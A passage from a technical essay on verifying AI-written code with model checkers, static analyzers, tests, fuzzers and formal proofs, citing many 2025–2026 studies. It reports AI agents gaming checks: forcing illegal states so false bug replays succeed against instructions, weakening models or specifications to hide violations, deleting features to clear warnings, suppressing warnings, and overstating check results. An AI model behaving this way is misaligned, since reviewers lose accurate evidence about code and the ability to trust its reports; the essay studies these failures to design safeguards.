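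Engineers can replay a counterexample on the real system. Another CCF counterexample, 34 states long, showed a leader wrongly treating log entries as committed. The team turned it into a 150-line test, which confirmed that the real program could make the same mistake. In *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, Eisele (2026) forced a simpler ordering of events in a stock-keeping program. Two callers each see that one item is left, and both then take it, which leaves a stock of −1. Eisele's test pauses both callers just after the check, so the failure occurs every time.

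If a model checker reports a counterexample because the model is wrong, replaying it honestly on the real system will usually not reproduce the violation, and only some time is wasted. But when the checker finds no violation, there is nothing to replay, so a wrong model can go unnoticed.

### Models recalled from the textbook

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI systems write TLA+ models of eleven real systems, ranging from a simple lock to parts of large databases. Each TLA+ model receives four scores, which measure whether its syntax is valid, how much of it TLC can run without errors, how many of the system's recorded actions it reproduces (its conformance), and how many of the system's required properties it satisfies.

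Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% on all four for the simple lock. It did far worse on Etcd's implementation of Raft, a published protocol that lets a group of servers agree on a shared log. Conformance was 7.7% when the AI wrote the model freely and 15.4% when it translated the code statement by statement. The other three language models tested did not get far enough on Etcd to receive a conformance score.

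By May 2026 the scores had risen. *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA*, a SIGOPS article by the benchmark's team, reports that most of eleven newer language models scored close to 100% on syntax. They averaged about 46% for conformance and 41% for the properties.

The team describes asking Claude for a model of Etcd's Raft code. Claude's model passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but it was the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper and had very little to do with Etcd. A model of leader election in ZooKeeper, a coordination service, had similar faults. ZooKeeper keeps only the latest vote from each server, but the model also kept the old votes, so it could reach states that the program can't. SIGOPS traces this pattern to formal-methods textbooks. The model also rejected messages from a later election round, which ZooKeeper accepts after updating its own round number,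 so it missed states that occur in every election.

This can produce a shared error. Suppose an AI builds a database on Raft and leaves out one of the protocol's conditions. When asked to model the code, the AI reproduces the published protocol, which includes the condition. The checker correctly reports that the protocol is safe, but the fault remains in the program. The AI assumed its code was standard Raft both when writing it and when modeling it, so the model reflects that assumption rather than the code.

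CCF had a fault of this type, although people wrote the code. Under Raft, a leader may not treat an entry from an earlier leader's term as committed just because most servers have a copy, but CCF's code did not enforce this rule. The team noticed the fault while comparing the code with the model, and would have missed it if they had copied the model from the Raft paper. Their first repair passed all the tests, but months later they revised the model to match the code more closely, and simulation showed that the repair was also unsafe.

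Some systems generate the checker's model from a description of the program instead of from its code. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes a design in which a language model produces a C program and a model for the NuSMV checker from the same description. The language model also produces a mapping between the two, which should make them more likely to agree. If it misreads the description, the error could still affect all three.

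### Connecting the model to the program

One way to prevent this is to derive the model from the source code by fixed rules. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recommend this for verifying an implementation. A rule-based translator makes mistakes too, but they don't depend on a language model's predictions of what the program does, and correcting a faulty rule corrects every model that used it. If the program lacks a Raft condition, the extracted model lacks it too, and the checker may find the consequences. However, real code contains a lot of detail, which makes state explosion worse.

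Trace validation tests a model written by a person or an AI against recorded runs of the program. Programmers add logging statements to the code, and TLC searches for a path through the model that matches the log. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) defines the test in terms of *S*, the set of runs that the model allows, and *T*, the set of runs consistent with the log. The model passes if at least one run is in both sets (*S* ∩ *T* ≠ ∅).

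An incomplete log makes *T* larger, because TLC may use any value where one is missing. TLC may then accept a run that the model should have ruled out. A log that recorded only the number of steps would match almost any model. Sparse logs also slow the search. For one protocol with twelve participants, TLC explored 74 states when the log was complete and 2.5 million when it contained only event names.

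Even with complete logs, a model can match the recorded runs by allowing behaviour that the real system does not. While Specula was modelling a database called Kudu, its AI agent made the model match a recorded run by letting a server overwrite the end of its log unconditionally, which also allowed a delayed message to erase committed data. Specula checks each repaired model against the protocol's safety properties, and this check exposed the bad repair.

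That safeguard can fail when the program really does have the fault. The agent may assume that the model is wrong and tighten it until the violation disappears. Cheng and colleagues expect trace validation to reject the tightened model, but it can do so only if a recorded run contains the faulty behaviour. Ordinary runs seldom contain rare orderings, which are the main reason for using a model checker. In a simple example from SIGOPS, one operation of a lock never occurred in the recorded runs, so it could not be assessed. The newsletter Computer Things reports a cruder version of this problem. When TLC found a race condition, an AI agent would often suggest changing the specification to allow race conditions.

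If the model can run as a program, developers can give it and the real program the same generated inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus call this a lighter check that catches some translation mistakes with little effort but doesn't prove that the two are equivalent. The model's author also doesn't have to foresee which inputs would reveal a difference.

A refinement proof goes further and shows that every run of the program corresponds to a run that the model allows, including runs that nobody recorded. Cirstea and colleagues considered this a "daunting task" for distributed programs, partly because ordinary programming languages don't let programmers control which steps are indivisible. Refinement proofs may become more common as AI reduces the work they require. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* (2026) describes a proof about a model of a blockchain's balance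 checks. The company later proved that the C++ function that performs those checks is equivalent to the model.

### The case for abstract models

A model can leave out parts of the program. Specula's model of a concurrent hash map, a data structure that several threads use at once, includes the markers and pointers that determine whether an entry can get lost. It omits the function that calculates where each entry goes, because none of the properties being checked depends on it. Leaving out such details lets the checker explore more of the behaviour that matters and makes the model easier to read. The voting fault in CCF was a mistake in the protocol's rules, and a model without most of the program's 63,000 lines was enough to find it.

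A review of the benchmark, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), therefore asks whether the conformance score penalises good abstraction. A model that combines several of the program's steps into one may serve human readers better but match fewer log entries. This is a fair objection to reading 46% as the share of each model that is correct. The benchmark reduces the problem by stating which actions a model must include, and the ZooKeeper errors were plainly mistakes, not simplifications. Tolmach and Klaus accept abstract models of protocols if someone also shows that the model covers the implementation's relevant behaviour. They write that AI-generated formalizations tend to lack this evidence.

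### Bugs found with AI-written models

Specula, which used Claude Opus 4.8 to model 48 open-source systems, found 249 bugs in them, of which 207 were new. Model checking revealed 200 of them, and the AI noticed the rest while reading and modelling the code. The median cost was $57 per system. One bug was a deadlock that had been in a GCC compiler library since 2021 and occurred only if a task finished after every other thread had started waiting. Specula reproduced it by adding a precisely timed delay. By the time of the paper, Cheng and colleagues had reported 89 bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68.

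Specula also shows that AI can exceed the benchmark's 46%. On five systems, its models scored 100% for conformance, compared with 70% for the same language model working as an ordinary coding agent and 75% for that agent with TLA+ tools. Specula found 62 bugs in those systems, while the two simpler agents found two and three. Better conformance is probably part of the reason, but Specula also checked more properties and cost 5 to 37 times as much as the plain agent.

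Smaller projects have had similar success. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes a tool that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a model and a safety property from only recorded runs of a small Etcd program. The tool produced a counterexample that matched an open Etcd bug report. The report is newer than Claude's training data, so Claude could not have recalled it. In *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026), an agent based on OpenAI's Codex wrote executable specifications for the software that isolates virtual machines on Android and found four previously unknown bugs.

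These results are good evidence for using AI-written models to look for bugs, but they don't show what share of bugs the models miss. All 48 of Specula's first models needed repairs. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a finished model may still differ from the code in ways that their checks don't catch, and that a bug that depends on such a difference would go undetected.

The AI that performs the replay can also make it unreliable. When Specula ran on the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the replay stage. The agent rejected 33 after failing to reproduce them. For the other six, it forced the running system into an illegal state to make the replay succeed, although its instructions prohibited this. Opus 4.8 did not do this under the same instructions, but a developer who receives a replayed bug from any model should check that the test reaches the fault through ordinary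 use of the system.

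## Static analyzers and their configuration

A static analyzer works directly on the program's text, so it doesn't need a separately written model, which might not match the program. But people still have to choose its rules and settings, and one wrong entry can make it report no faults when there is a real one.

### Analysis that covers every run

An analyzer can raise a false alarm, which is a warning about code that has no fault, or it can miss a real fault. Some analyzers accept false alarms to avoid missing any fault of a particular type. They do this by over-approximation, reasoning about a set of values that includes everything the program could produce and perhaps some values that it couldn't.

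Interval analysis is a simple example. For each variable, it keeps only the lowest and highest possible values. The following C code fills an array of ten elements, numbered 0 to 9, with zeros:

```
int a[10];
int i = 0;
while (i < 10) {
    a[i] = 0;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The analyzer must determine which values `i` can have when the program tests the loop condition. At first `i` is 0, so the interval is [0, 0]. One pass through the loop extends it to [0, 1] and a second to [0, 2]. Following every pass of a longer loop could take too long, so if the upper limit keeps growing, the analyzer replaces it with infinity and continues with [0, ∞]. This step is called widening.

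The analyzer then goes through the loop again and applies the condition, which lets only values below 10 enter, so `i` is in [0, 9] when the program writes to `a[i]`. Adding one gives [1, 10], and including the starting value gives [0, 10] at the test. Another pass changes nothing, so the analyzer stops. Every number in [0, 9] is a valid position, so no run of this code writes outside the array. If the programmer had written `i <= 10`, the interval inside the loop would be [0, 10], and the analyzer would warn that `a[10]` does not exist.

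False alarms arise because intervals don't record how variables relate to each other. Suppose `x` can be anything from 0 to 9 and `y` is a copy of `x`. Then `x - y` is always 0, but the analyzer tracks only the two ranges and calculates [−9, 9]. It warns about `a[x - y]`, although that access is safe.

The guarantee holds only if the analyzer is correct and handles every language feature the program uses. An analyzer that uses intervals does not necessarily provide it. Infer, an open-source analyzer from Meta, uses intervals to look for writes past the end of an array. But Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026), in *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, point out that Infer does not try to prove code free of errors, and that it misses some errors and raises false alarms.

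### Patterns and data flow

Many everyday tools look for likely faults, but code that gets no warning may still be faulty. A pattern matcher such as Semgrep searches for code of a certain form, such as a call that runs a shell command. Other tools, such as CodeQL, can follow data through a program from a source, where outside data enters (such as a web form), to a sink, where that data could do harm (such as a database query). This is called taint analysis, and it also needs a list of functions that make data safe along the way.

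Taint analysis produces false alarms when it can't determine that untrusted data never reaches a sensitive operation. *ZeroFalse* (2025) gives an example in which list operations keep a user's input out of a database query, but the analyzer doesn't model those operations precisely enough, so it reports a flow.

Static analyzers can miss most of the insecure programs they check. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and a similar tool, Bandit, on Python programs written by three language models. On one set of tasks, 62% to 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model. The two tools flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those insecure programs, because many of the weaknesses have no recognisable pattern. On another set, chosen because analyzers tend to flag its solutions, the tools flagged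 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, but also most of the secure ones.

*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) found that Semgrep flagged 46.5% of vulnerable C and C++ cases and 47.9% of repaired ones. Some of the warnings on repaired code may have been correct, since that code may have had other faults. But a warning did not indicate whether the known vulnerability was still there.

### The Illusion of Safety

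Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, compared several kinds of tool on the same 8,918 C++ programs, written for 851 programming-contest tasks. Three language models wrote 7,223 of them and people wrote the other 1,695. The researchers used two static analyzers (cppcheck and clang-tidy), a bounded model checker (ESBMC), and runtime checks, which monitor a program for illegal memory access and invalid arithmetic while it runs on test inputs.

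| Check | AI-written programs flagged | Human-written programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime checks (of programs that compiled) | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC (of programs it could decide) | 56.9% | 60.1% |
| cppcheck | 38.3% | 45.1% |
| clang-tidy | 30.4% | 59.2% |

The runtime checks flagged AI-written code 3.6 times as often as human code. After adjusting for task differences and the number of tests each program passed, Mahmud and colleagues found that AI authorship roughly doubled the odds of a violation. Clang-tidy flagged human code about twice as often as AI code, and the researchers could not explain why. Most of cppcheck's warnings concerned code quality rather than security, and longer programs received more of them.

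Mahmud and colleagues conclude that static analysis alone would wrongly suggest that the AI code was no riskier than the human code. That is fair for the whole collection, but it may not hold for code that has already passed its tests. Among programs that passed every test, the runtime checks flagged 1.8% of the AI-written ones and 3.6% of the human ones. Only 19% of the AI programs passed every test, against 75% of the human programs, so the two groups are hard to compare. The models were also fairly small and are now well behind the best, so these rates are a poor guide to current AI code.

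The study also measured how far the runtime checks and ESBMC agreed. Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the runtime checks flagged 657, ESBMC flagged 1,280 and both flagged 120. The overlap is only 7% of the programs that either method flagged. Mahmud and colleagues give no such figure for the static analyzers.

The low agreement is limited evidence that the two methods are diverse and that using both will catch many more faults. ESBMC did not flag 537 of the programs that failed a runtime check, but in 438 of these cases it ran out of time, couldn't read the code or stopped with an error. In the other direction, many of the violations ESBMC reported require inputs that the contest rules exclude, such as a list length of minus two billion.

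Among the programs that ESBMC could decide, it reported a violation in 55% of those that failed a runtime check and in 60% of the rest, so its verdict was almost no help in predicting a runtime failure. Two tools can disagree because each finds real faults that the other misses, or because one often fails to run or raises false alarms. Only the first kind of disagreement lowers the joint miss rate, which the study can't calculate because it has no list of real faults.

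The remaining 99 programs provide more direct evidence of useful diversity, because ESBMC passed them but they failed a runtime check. In one, a counter overflows after more than two billion passes through a loop, but ESBMC was set to examine only ten.

### Repairing code with an analyzer's findings

An AI can also use an analyzer's reports to repair code. Dolcetti and colleagues tested this with four models that are now old: two sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 7B and Mixtral. The models wrote 356 C programs that compiled. Infer reported 44 faults in them, and the researchers confirmed 39 by hand.

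The models performed poorly on this code. The researchers asked each model whether particular types of fault were present, and in 25 cases the correct answer was yes. Gemma found 23 of these, but it answered yes so often that only about 30% of its answers were right. The smaller Llama found one, yet at least 97% of its answers were right, because nearly all the correct answers were no. These scores assume that Infer was right, since any fault it had missed counted as absent.

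When the models had Infer's findings and up to six repair attempts, they removed about 77% of the reported faults, and the best two removed 89%. Dolcetti and colleagues measured this by running Infer again, so the result shows only that the warnings disappeared.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) compared how well newer models repair code with and without a checker's findings. Wynter took 25 proposed code changes and planted 31 violations of project rules, such as a module using a part of the system it was not allowed to access. Claude Fable 5.1 repaired 45% of the changes when it had to find the problems itself and 93% when a commercial checker reported them. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate rose from 46% to 90%. A repair counted only if the code still compiled and kept its new feature. Wynter's company sells the checker, so the exact figures warrant caution, but the improvement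 is very large.

The requirement to keep the feature matters because an agent can clear an analyzer's findings by deleting the code. The checker normally flagged the deletion of a newly added file. With that check switched off, Sonnet cleared the findings by removing the feature in 29 of 125 runs, compared with 2 when it was on. Agents also removed the feature without an analyzer, as Fable did in 44 of the 125 runs in which it worked alone.

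A clean report is also weaker evidence of security if an AI has revised the code to get it. On tasks that analyzers tend to flag, Lunghi and colleagues made 12 comparisons between ordinary code and code that a model had written using an analyzer's warnings. The share of working programs with a clean report rose significantly in all 12. The share that worked and that a separate AI judge labeled secure rose significantly in only two. The judge's labels agreed moderately well with those of human experts.

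Running a second analyzer at the end may not help much if its rules overlap with those of the first. When Semgrep guided the model, Bandit's warnings also fell, but Lunghi and colleagues note that the two tools have similar rules for the most common patterns. The models could also follow a warning too readily. One Semgrep rule flags a network setting that the task explicitly required. Although their instructions gave priority to the task, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the program unreachable.

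### One missing sink

Suppose an AI writes a Python program that converts images. It receives a file name from a web request and passes a command to the operating system through an imaginary library called shellkit:

```
name = request.args["file"]
shellkit.run("convert " + name)
```

An attacker can send `x.png; rm -r data` as the file name. The system then runs two commands, and the second deletes the `data` directory. Taint analysis should catch this standard fault.

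The analyzer's configuration lists `request.args` as a source, and `os.system` and `subprocess.run`, Python's usual ways of running a command, as sinks. The analyzer does not examine the code of outside libraries, so it follows the file name only as far as `shellkit.run`. That function is not on the list of sinks, so the analyzer reports nothing. If someone adds `shellkit.run` to the list, the same analysis produces a warning.

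The AI could easily make the same error in the program and in the list. If it believed that shellkit makes commands safe when it wrote the program, it would leave `shellkit.run` off the list for the same reason.

Other settings can hide the same fault:

| Setting | How it can hide the fault |
|---|---|
| Enabled rules | The rule about shell commands is off |
| Sources | The list leaves out web requests |
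| Library stubs (short descriptions that replace a library's code) | A stub says that a function makes its input safe when it doesn't |
| Excluded paths | The analyzer never reads the file |
| Severity threshold | The analyzer finds the fault but ranks it too low to report |
| Suppression comments | A comment in the code tells the analyzer to ignore the line |
| Triage (sorting warnings into real faults and false alarms) | Someone dismisses the warning |

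*The Illusion of Safety* shows how much an analyzer's setup can change a result. ESBMC uses its own models of the standard C++ libraries, which conflict with a header file that many contest programmers include. Mainly for this reason, ESBMC at first failed to read 90% of the human programs, compared with 23% of Gemma's. After Mahmud and colleagues replaced the header and made two other small edits, the human figure fell to 21.5%. Counting unread programs as clean before these edits would have made the human code look much safer than Gemma's.

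Default settings can't cover rules that exist only in one project, so someone has to write the missing rules. Wynter ran nine free analysis tools on their default settings, and together they detected 8 of the 31 planted violations.

### When AI writes the configuration

AI can write useful rules for faults that someone has already identified. In *QLCoder* (2025), an AI system wrote CodeQL queries for known vulnerabilities. About half detected the vulnerability without raising a false alarm on the repaired version. CodeQL's standard queries detected only 20% of the vulnerabilities used for comparison.

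*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 300 tasks based on known vulnerabilities and their repairs. On average, the agents wrote a rule that distinguished the vulnerable version from the repaired one in 74% of attempts. Only 32% also met the benchmark's other requirements, which covered false alarms, rules that fit only the example, and quality as judged by another AI. The best combination of model and agent software reached 45%.

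These agents could see the fault and its repair before they wrote the rule. An AI that configures an analyzer for its own new program has neither, and it may not write a rule for a type of fault it doesn't recognise.

Compiling lists of sources and sinks is a promising use of AI, because many projects have their own undocumented ways of receiving and sending data. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) attributes both misses and false alarms to fixed lists. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (2026) compared an AI approach with FlowDroid, an established analyzer for Android apps. For a fair comparison, FlowDroid first received every source and sink the AI had identified. The AI still reported 17 additional flows, 16 of them real, but missed several that FlowDroid found.

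Letting an AI add sources and sinks is safer than letting it remove them, because a wrong addition causes a false alarm, while a wrong removal can hide a fault. The opposite is true of the list of functions that make data safe, because a wrong addition there can hide a fault.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, reports that the best AI triage techniques removed 94% to 98% of false alarms. The value of triage also depends on how many real faults the AI dismisses. Suppose an analyzer gives 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are real. If an AI dismisses 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the real faults, developers see 135 warnings, of which 90 are real. They have far fewer warnings to check, but they no longer see ten real faults that the analyzer found. If the same AI also reviews the code, it may well overlook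 those faults again.

An AI reviewer can also trust an analyzer too much. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models C and C++ functions with notes from an analyzer, some deliberately false. A false note that a safety check was present reduced detection of real faults by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy. The models often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

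One of the models, DeepSeek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked to verify each claim separately, it refuted about three-quarters of both. Giving it those results raised its accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points, but a second model improved by only six, which was not statistically significant. A wrong stub could therefore mislead both the analyzer and the AI reviewer that reads its output, although a team might count them as two independent checks.

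Some agents also write suppression comments. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an agent that processes warnings from the analyzer SonarQube. The agent repairs the code if it considers the warning real and suppresses the warning otherwise. Suppression is sometimes right. In one case, SonarQube advised deleting a field that appeared unused, but a library used it, so deleting it would have broken the program.

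The agent classified 30.4% of 1,000 warnings as false alarms. Joos and colleagues checked 291 classifications by hand and found 91.8% correct, but this figure does not separate real faults classified as false alarms from false alarms classified as real faults. Before accepting a change, the system checks that the project builds, the warning is gone and the tests pass. These checks suit repairs, but a comment that wrongly suppresses a real fault would normally pass all three.

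There seems to be no published count of how often coding agents add suppressions in ordinary projects. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents designed to add suppressions when they can't resolve a type error without changing what the program does. The agents also mark suspected bugs for human review. In one case in *Mid-Harness* (2026), an AI verifier compared two proposals to silence a TypeScript error in the configuration and preferred the one that used the correct setting. This may have been reasonable, since the agent was not allowed to change the test file that caused the error, but the verifier was judging how well each proposal would silence the error.

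### Keeping the configuration independent

The most useful safeguard is a baseline configuration that someone other than the designing AI writes and that the AI can't change. In Wynter's experiment, the agents could read the project's rule files but not edit them. A team could let an agent propose stricter settings freely but require a person's approval for any change that reduces what the analyzer reports, such as a new exclusion, a higher severity threshold or an addition to the list of functions that make data safe.

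Every such change, suppression and dismissed warning should be logged with its author and reason, so that reviewers can read the warnings that disappeared as well as the ones that remain. The suppression comment used in *AgenticTyper* causes an error once there is nothing left to suppress, so old comments don't accumulate unnoticed.

The analyzer's report should also list the files it could not read and the checks that timed out. The report should go directly to the reviewer, because an agent's summary may be wrong. *AgentLens* (2026) found overstated or unverifiable claims about checks in 13 of 32 reviews of coding agents' work, including claims of success after a check had failed.

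Seeded faults can test whether the configuration works. For each important rule, the team keeps a small program with a known fault and a repaired version, as He and colleagues did with real vulnerabilities. After every change to the configuration, the analyzer should flag the faulty version and accept the repaired one. When choosing faults, the team should start from the libraries that the program uses, not from the analyzer's own list. In the image example, a seeded fault that used `os.system` would produce a warning and suggest that the configuration was sound, while only one that used `shellkit.run` would expose the missing sink.

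## Tests, fuzzers and AI-written test harnesses

The missing sink in the image converter would have mattered less if someone had run the program with the file name `x.png; rm -r data` and checked whether the `data` directory still existed. Running a program is mechanical and needs no list of dangerous functions, but someone has to think of trying that file name and decide that a missing directory counts as a failure.

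The second decision is usually harder to automate. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the oracle problem as determining automatically whether a program's output is correct for a given input. A few behaviours, such as crashes and memory corruption, are wrong in any program, so a general tool can detect them. Judging anything else requires knowledge of what the particular program is for.

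### A test that protects a bug

Suppose an AI writes a Python function that splits a bill, in cents, among several people:

```python
def split(total, people):
    share = total // people
    return [share] * people
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down. If three people share 100 cents, each pays 33 and one cent goes missing. If the AI then writes a test by working out what its code returns, the test could look like this:

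```python
def test_split():
    assert split(100, 3) == [33, 33, 33]
```

The test passes and runs every line of the function, so a coverage report would show 100%. If a programmer later corrects the function so that one person pays 34 cents, this test will fail and the correction will look like a bug.

A property test states a rule that should hold for all inputs, and a library such as Hypothesis generates the inputs:

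```python
@given(integers(0, 10000), integers(1, 20))
def test_nothing_lost(total, people):
    assert sum(split(total, people)) == total
```

Hypothesis will quickly find a bill that breaks the rule. It then looks for a simpler failing case, such as one cent split between two people who both pay nothing. The person who wrote the rule did not need to know the correct shares for any bill.

The rule is incomplete, since a function that charges everything to the first person passes. It can also contain the original mistake. An AI that treats rounding down as correct may write `<=` instead of `==`, and the faulty function then satisfies the rule for every input.

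Anthropic had an agent write property tests for popular Python libraries, including NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, and found hundreds of potential bugs. Because the agent was testing existing libraries rather than code it had just written, it had less opportunity to repeat the programmer's mistake in the properties it tested.

### Tests written after the code

Models often write tests for code they have just written. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (July 2026), Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured how this affects the tests. They used five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) and short programming tasks from three benchmarks. The models wrote ten programs for each task, and the researchers kept those that gave wrong answers without crashing. They discarded any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, because those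 faults were too easy to find, and then chose the program with the least obvious fault for each task.

The main comparison was between two ways of asking the model for tests. In one, the conversation already contained the task and the faulty program, as if the model had just written it. In the other, the model saw only the task, in a fresh session. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one.

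Models that had the faulty program in the conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for those given only the task. The gap was statistically significant for every model and ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini. In a related experiment, tests based on both the task and the code did little better than tests based on the code alone. When given the code, the models seem to have made little use of the task. Asking them to reason step by step or to verify their own tests did not close the gap.

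The two sets of tests covered about the same share of the code. Haiku wrote 7,789 tests when it was given the code and had to verify its work, and 4,374 when it was given only the task, but the smaller set detected more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test triggered a fault, meaning that the faulty and correct programs behaved differently on the test's input. The tests based only on the task often triggered the fewest faults but still detected the most. This suggests that the other tests often triggered faults but had the wrong expected result.

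The important difference in the study was whether the model could see the code, although the title refers to the order of the work. A team could therefore get the same benefit by requesting the tests after the code is finished, in a new session that contains only the requirement. A new session won't help if the model misreads the requirement the same way each time. Even the better tests missed three-quarters of the faults, although the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult ones. The models were also fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

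Hiding the code has a drawback, because a tester who can see it may find inputs that are more likely to cause failures. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) avoids this conflict by taking only the inputs from a test and asking a model for the expected result. The model sees the task description but not the faulty program. A team could do the same with two sessions, one that chooses inputs while seeing the code and one that supplies the expected results without seeing it.

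Tools that generate regression tests make the problem worse. A regression test records what a program does now, so developers notice if a later change breaks it. The tools therefore keep only tests that pass on the current code. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to SciPy, pandas and the quantum-computing library Qiskit. They used only faults that each project's own tests missed, and had an AI write tests for each faulty change.

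Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the AI's tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Existing tools would have discarded the revealing tests because they failed on the current code, but the researchers kept them to count them. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that had enforced a fault still did so.

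The planted faults were small automatic alterations, so the rates for real bugs may differ. But the result is a good reason not to treat more passing tests as more evidence that a program is correct, because some of those tests would fail if someone fixed the program.

### Fuzzers and crash detectors

A fuzzer doesn't need an expected result for each input. Its usual oracle is a crash, or a report from a sanitizer that the program accessed memory illegally. Somebody still has to write a harness that connects the fuzzer to the program. A harness in C for an image library could look like this:

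```c
int test_one(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size < 8) return 0;
    Image *img = decode(data, size);
    if (img) free_image(img);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer starts with a few sample files, makes random changes to them and calls the harness with each result. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches. They keep any input that reaches new code and change it further, so the search gradually gets deeper into the program.

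As Ghanem noted, a sanitizer's result does not depend on how familiar the code looks. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a function that checks whether an image's pixel format matches the expected colour space before the program relies on that match to use memory. If a file uses a certain wildcard value, the check passes without comparing the number of colour channels. The check still looks sound, and an AI agent reading the code marks it as secure. An AI that had written the check could well approve it too. If a fuzzer tried the wildcard and the program then accessed memory illegally, a sanitizer would report it.

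The harness limits what the fuzzer can find. The one above skips files shorter than eight bytes, so it would never expose a crash on a seven-byte file. It doesn't call the function that saves images. It also discards the decoded image without checking it, so a decoder that turned every picture upside down would pass.

The first of these gaps could easily come from an error shared by the decoder and the test harness. If an AI wrote the decoder assuming that every file has an eight-byte header, it might make the harness skip shorter files for the same reason. The fuzzer could then run for months without giving the decoder a file that breaks this assumption.

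### Faults that do not cause a crash

The upside-down picture is an example of a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as a case where software violates the implicit rules, or invariants, for how it should work. The researchers tested whether AI could find 21 logic bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, and the rest were in an image library and two compression libraries.

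*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 received the unrepaired source code and tried four methods. In agentic code review, it read the code and tested its suspicions. In an informal correctness proof, it tried to argue that the code was correct and treated any failure of the argument as a possible bug. For the other two methods, it helped to run a fuzzer and a symbolic execution engine, which treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that would lead to a violation. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input on which the repaired and unrepaired versions gave different results.

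| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| AI-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| AI-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

The researchers chose bugs of a type that crash detectors rarely catch, so fuzzing's score of zero does not measure how useful fuzzers are in general. It's more surprising that fuzzing found only one bug when the model had the rule that the program broke. The lack of a rule can't be the only obstacle. It may also be hard to turn the rule into a check that a fuzzer can use, or to find an input that breaks it.

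Knowing the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs found by code review. This result, which comes from real bugs instead of planted ones, supports Zietsman's argument that a reviewer needs a separate statement of intent. Newer models depend less on such a statement. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug in review, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. AI review and fuzzing look like a good combination, since each can find faults that the other tends to miss. But the benchmark used established software, so it doesn't measure how often a model recognises a broken rule in code it wrote itself.

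The researchers also found new bugs in software including macOS, the Rust compiler and the eBPF verifier. The last two are non-learned checkers. Rust's compiler is supposed to reject any program that could misuse memory, unless the programmer has marked the code as unsafe. The eBPF verifier decides whether a small program is safe to run inside the Linux kernel. In *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude wrote a five-line program that the compiler accepted as safe although it read freed memory. Claude also found more than 100 flaws in the eBPF verifier. A few of these bugs may matter little when a checker only has to catch honest mistakes, but anyone relying on such a checker against a capable AI should expect it to have exploitable faults, as Lean's kernel did.

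### Turning fuzzing harnesses into theorems

Even a good fuzzer tries only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose a decoder fails only when a four-byte number in the file has one particular value. There are about 4.3 billion possible values, so 100 million random attempts would have a 2.3% chance of finding the failure. Feedback from the program can improve those odds, but a proof that the decoder never fails would cover every value.

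In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published work that combined the two approaches. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, so they already had harnesses.

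The researchers automatically converted the harnesses into formal specifications, and Claude wrote proofs in Rocq that the compiled programs met them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the number of entry points, which are the places where a harness calls into a library. For each one, the theorem has roughly this form:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, Run(H, x) ends in a normal exit

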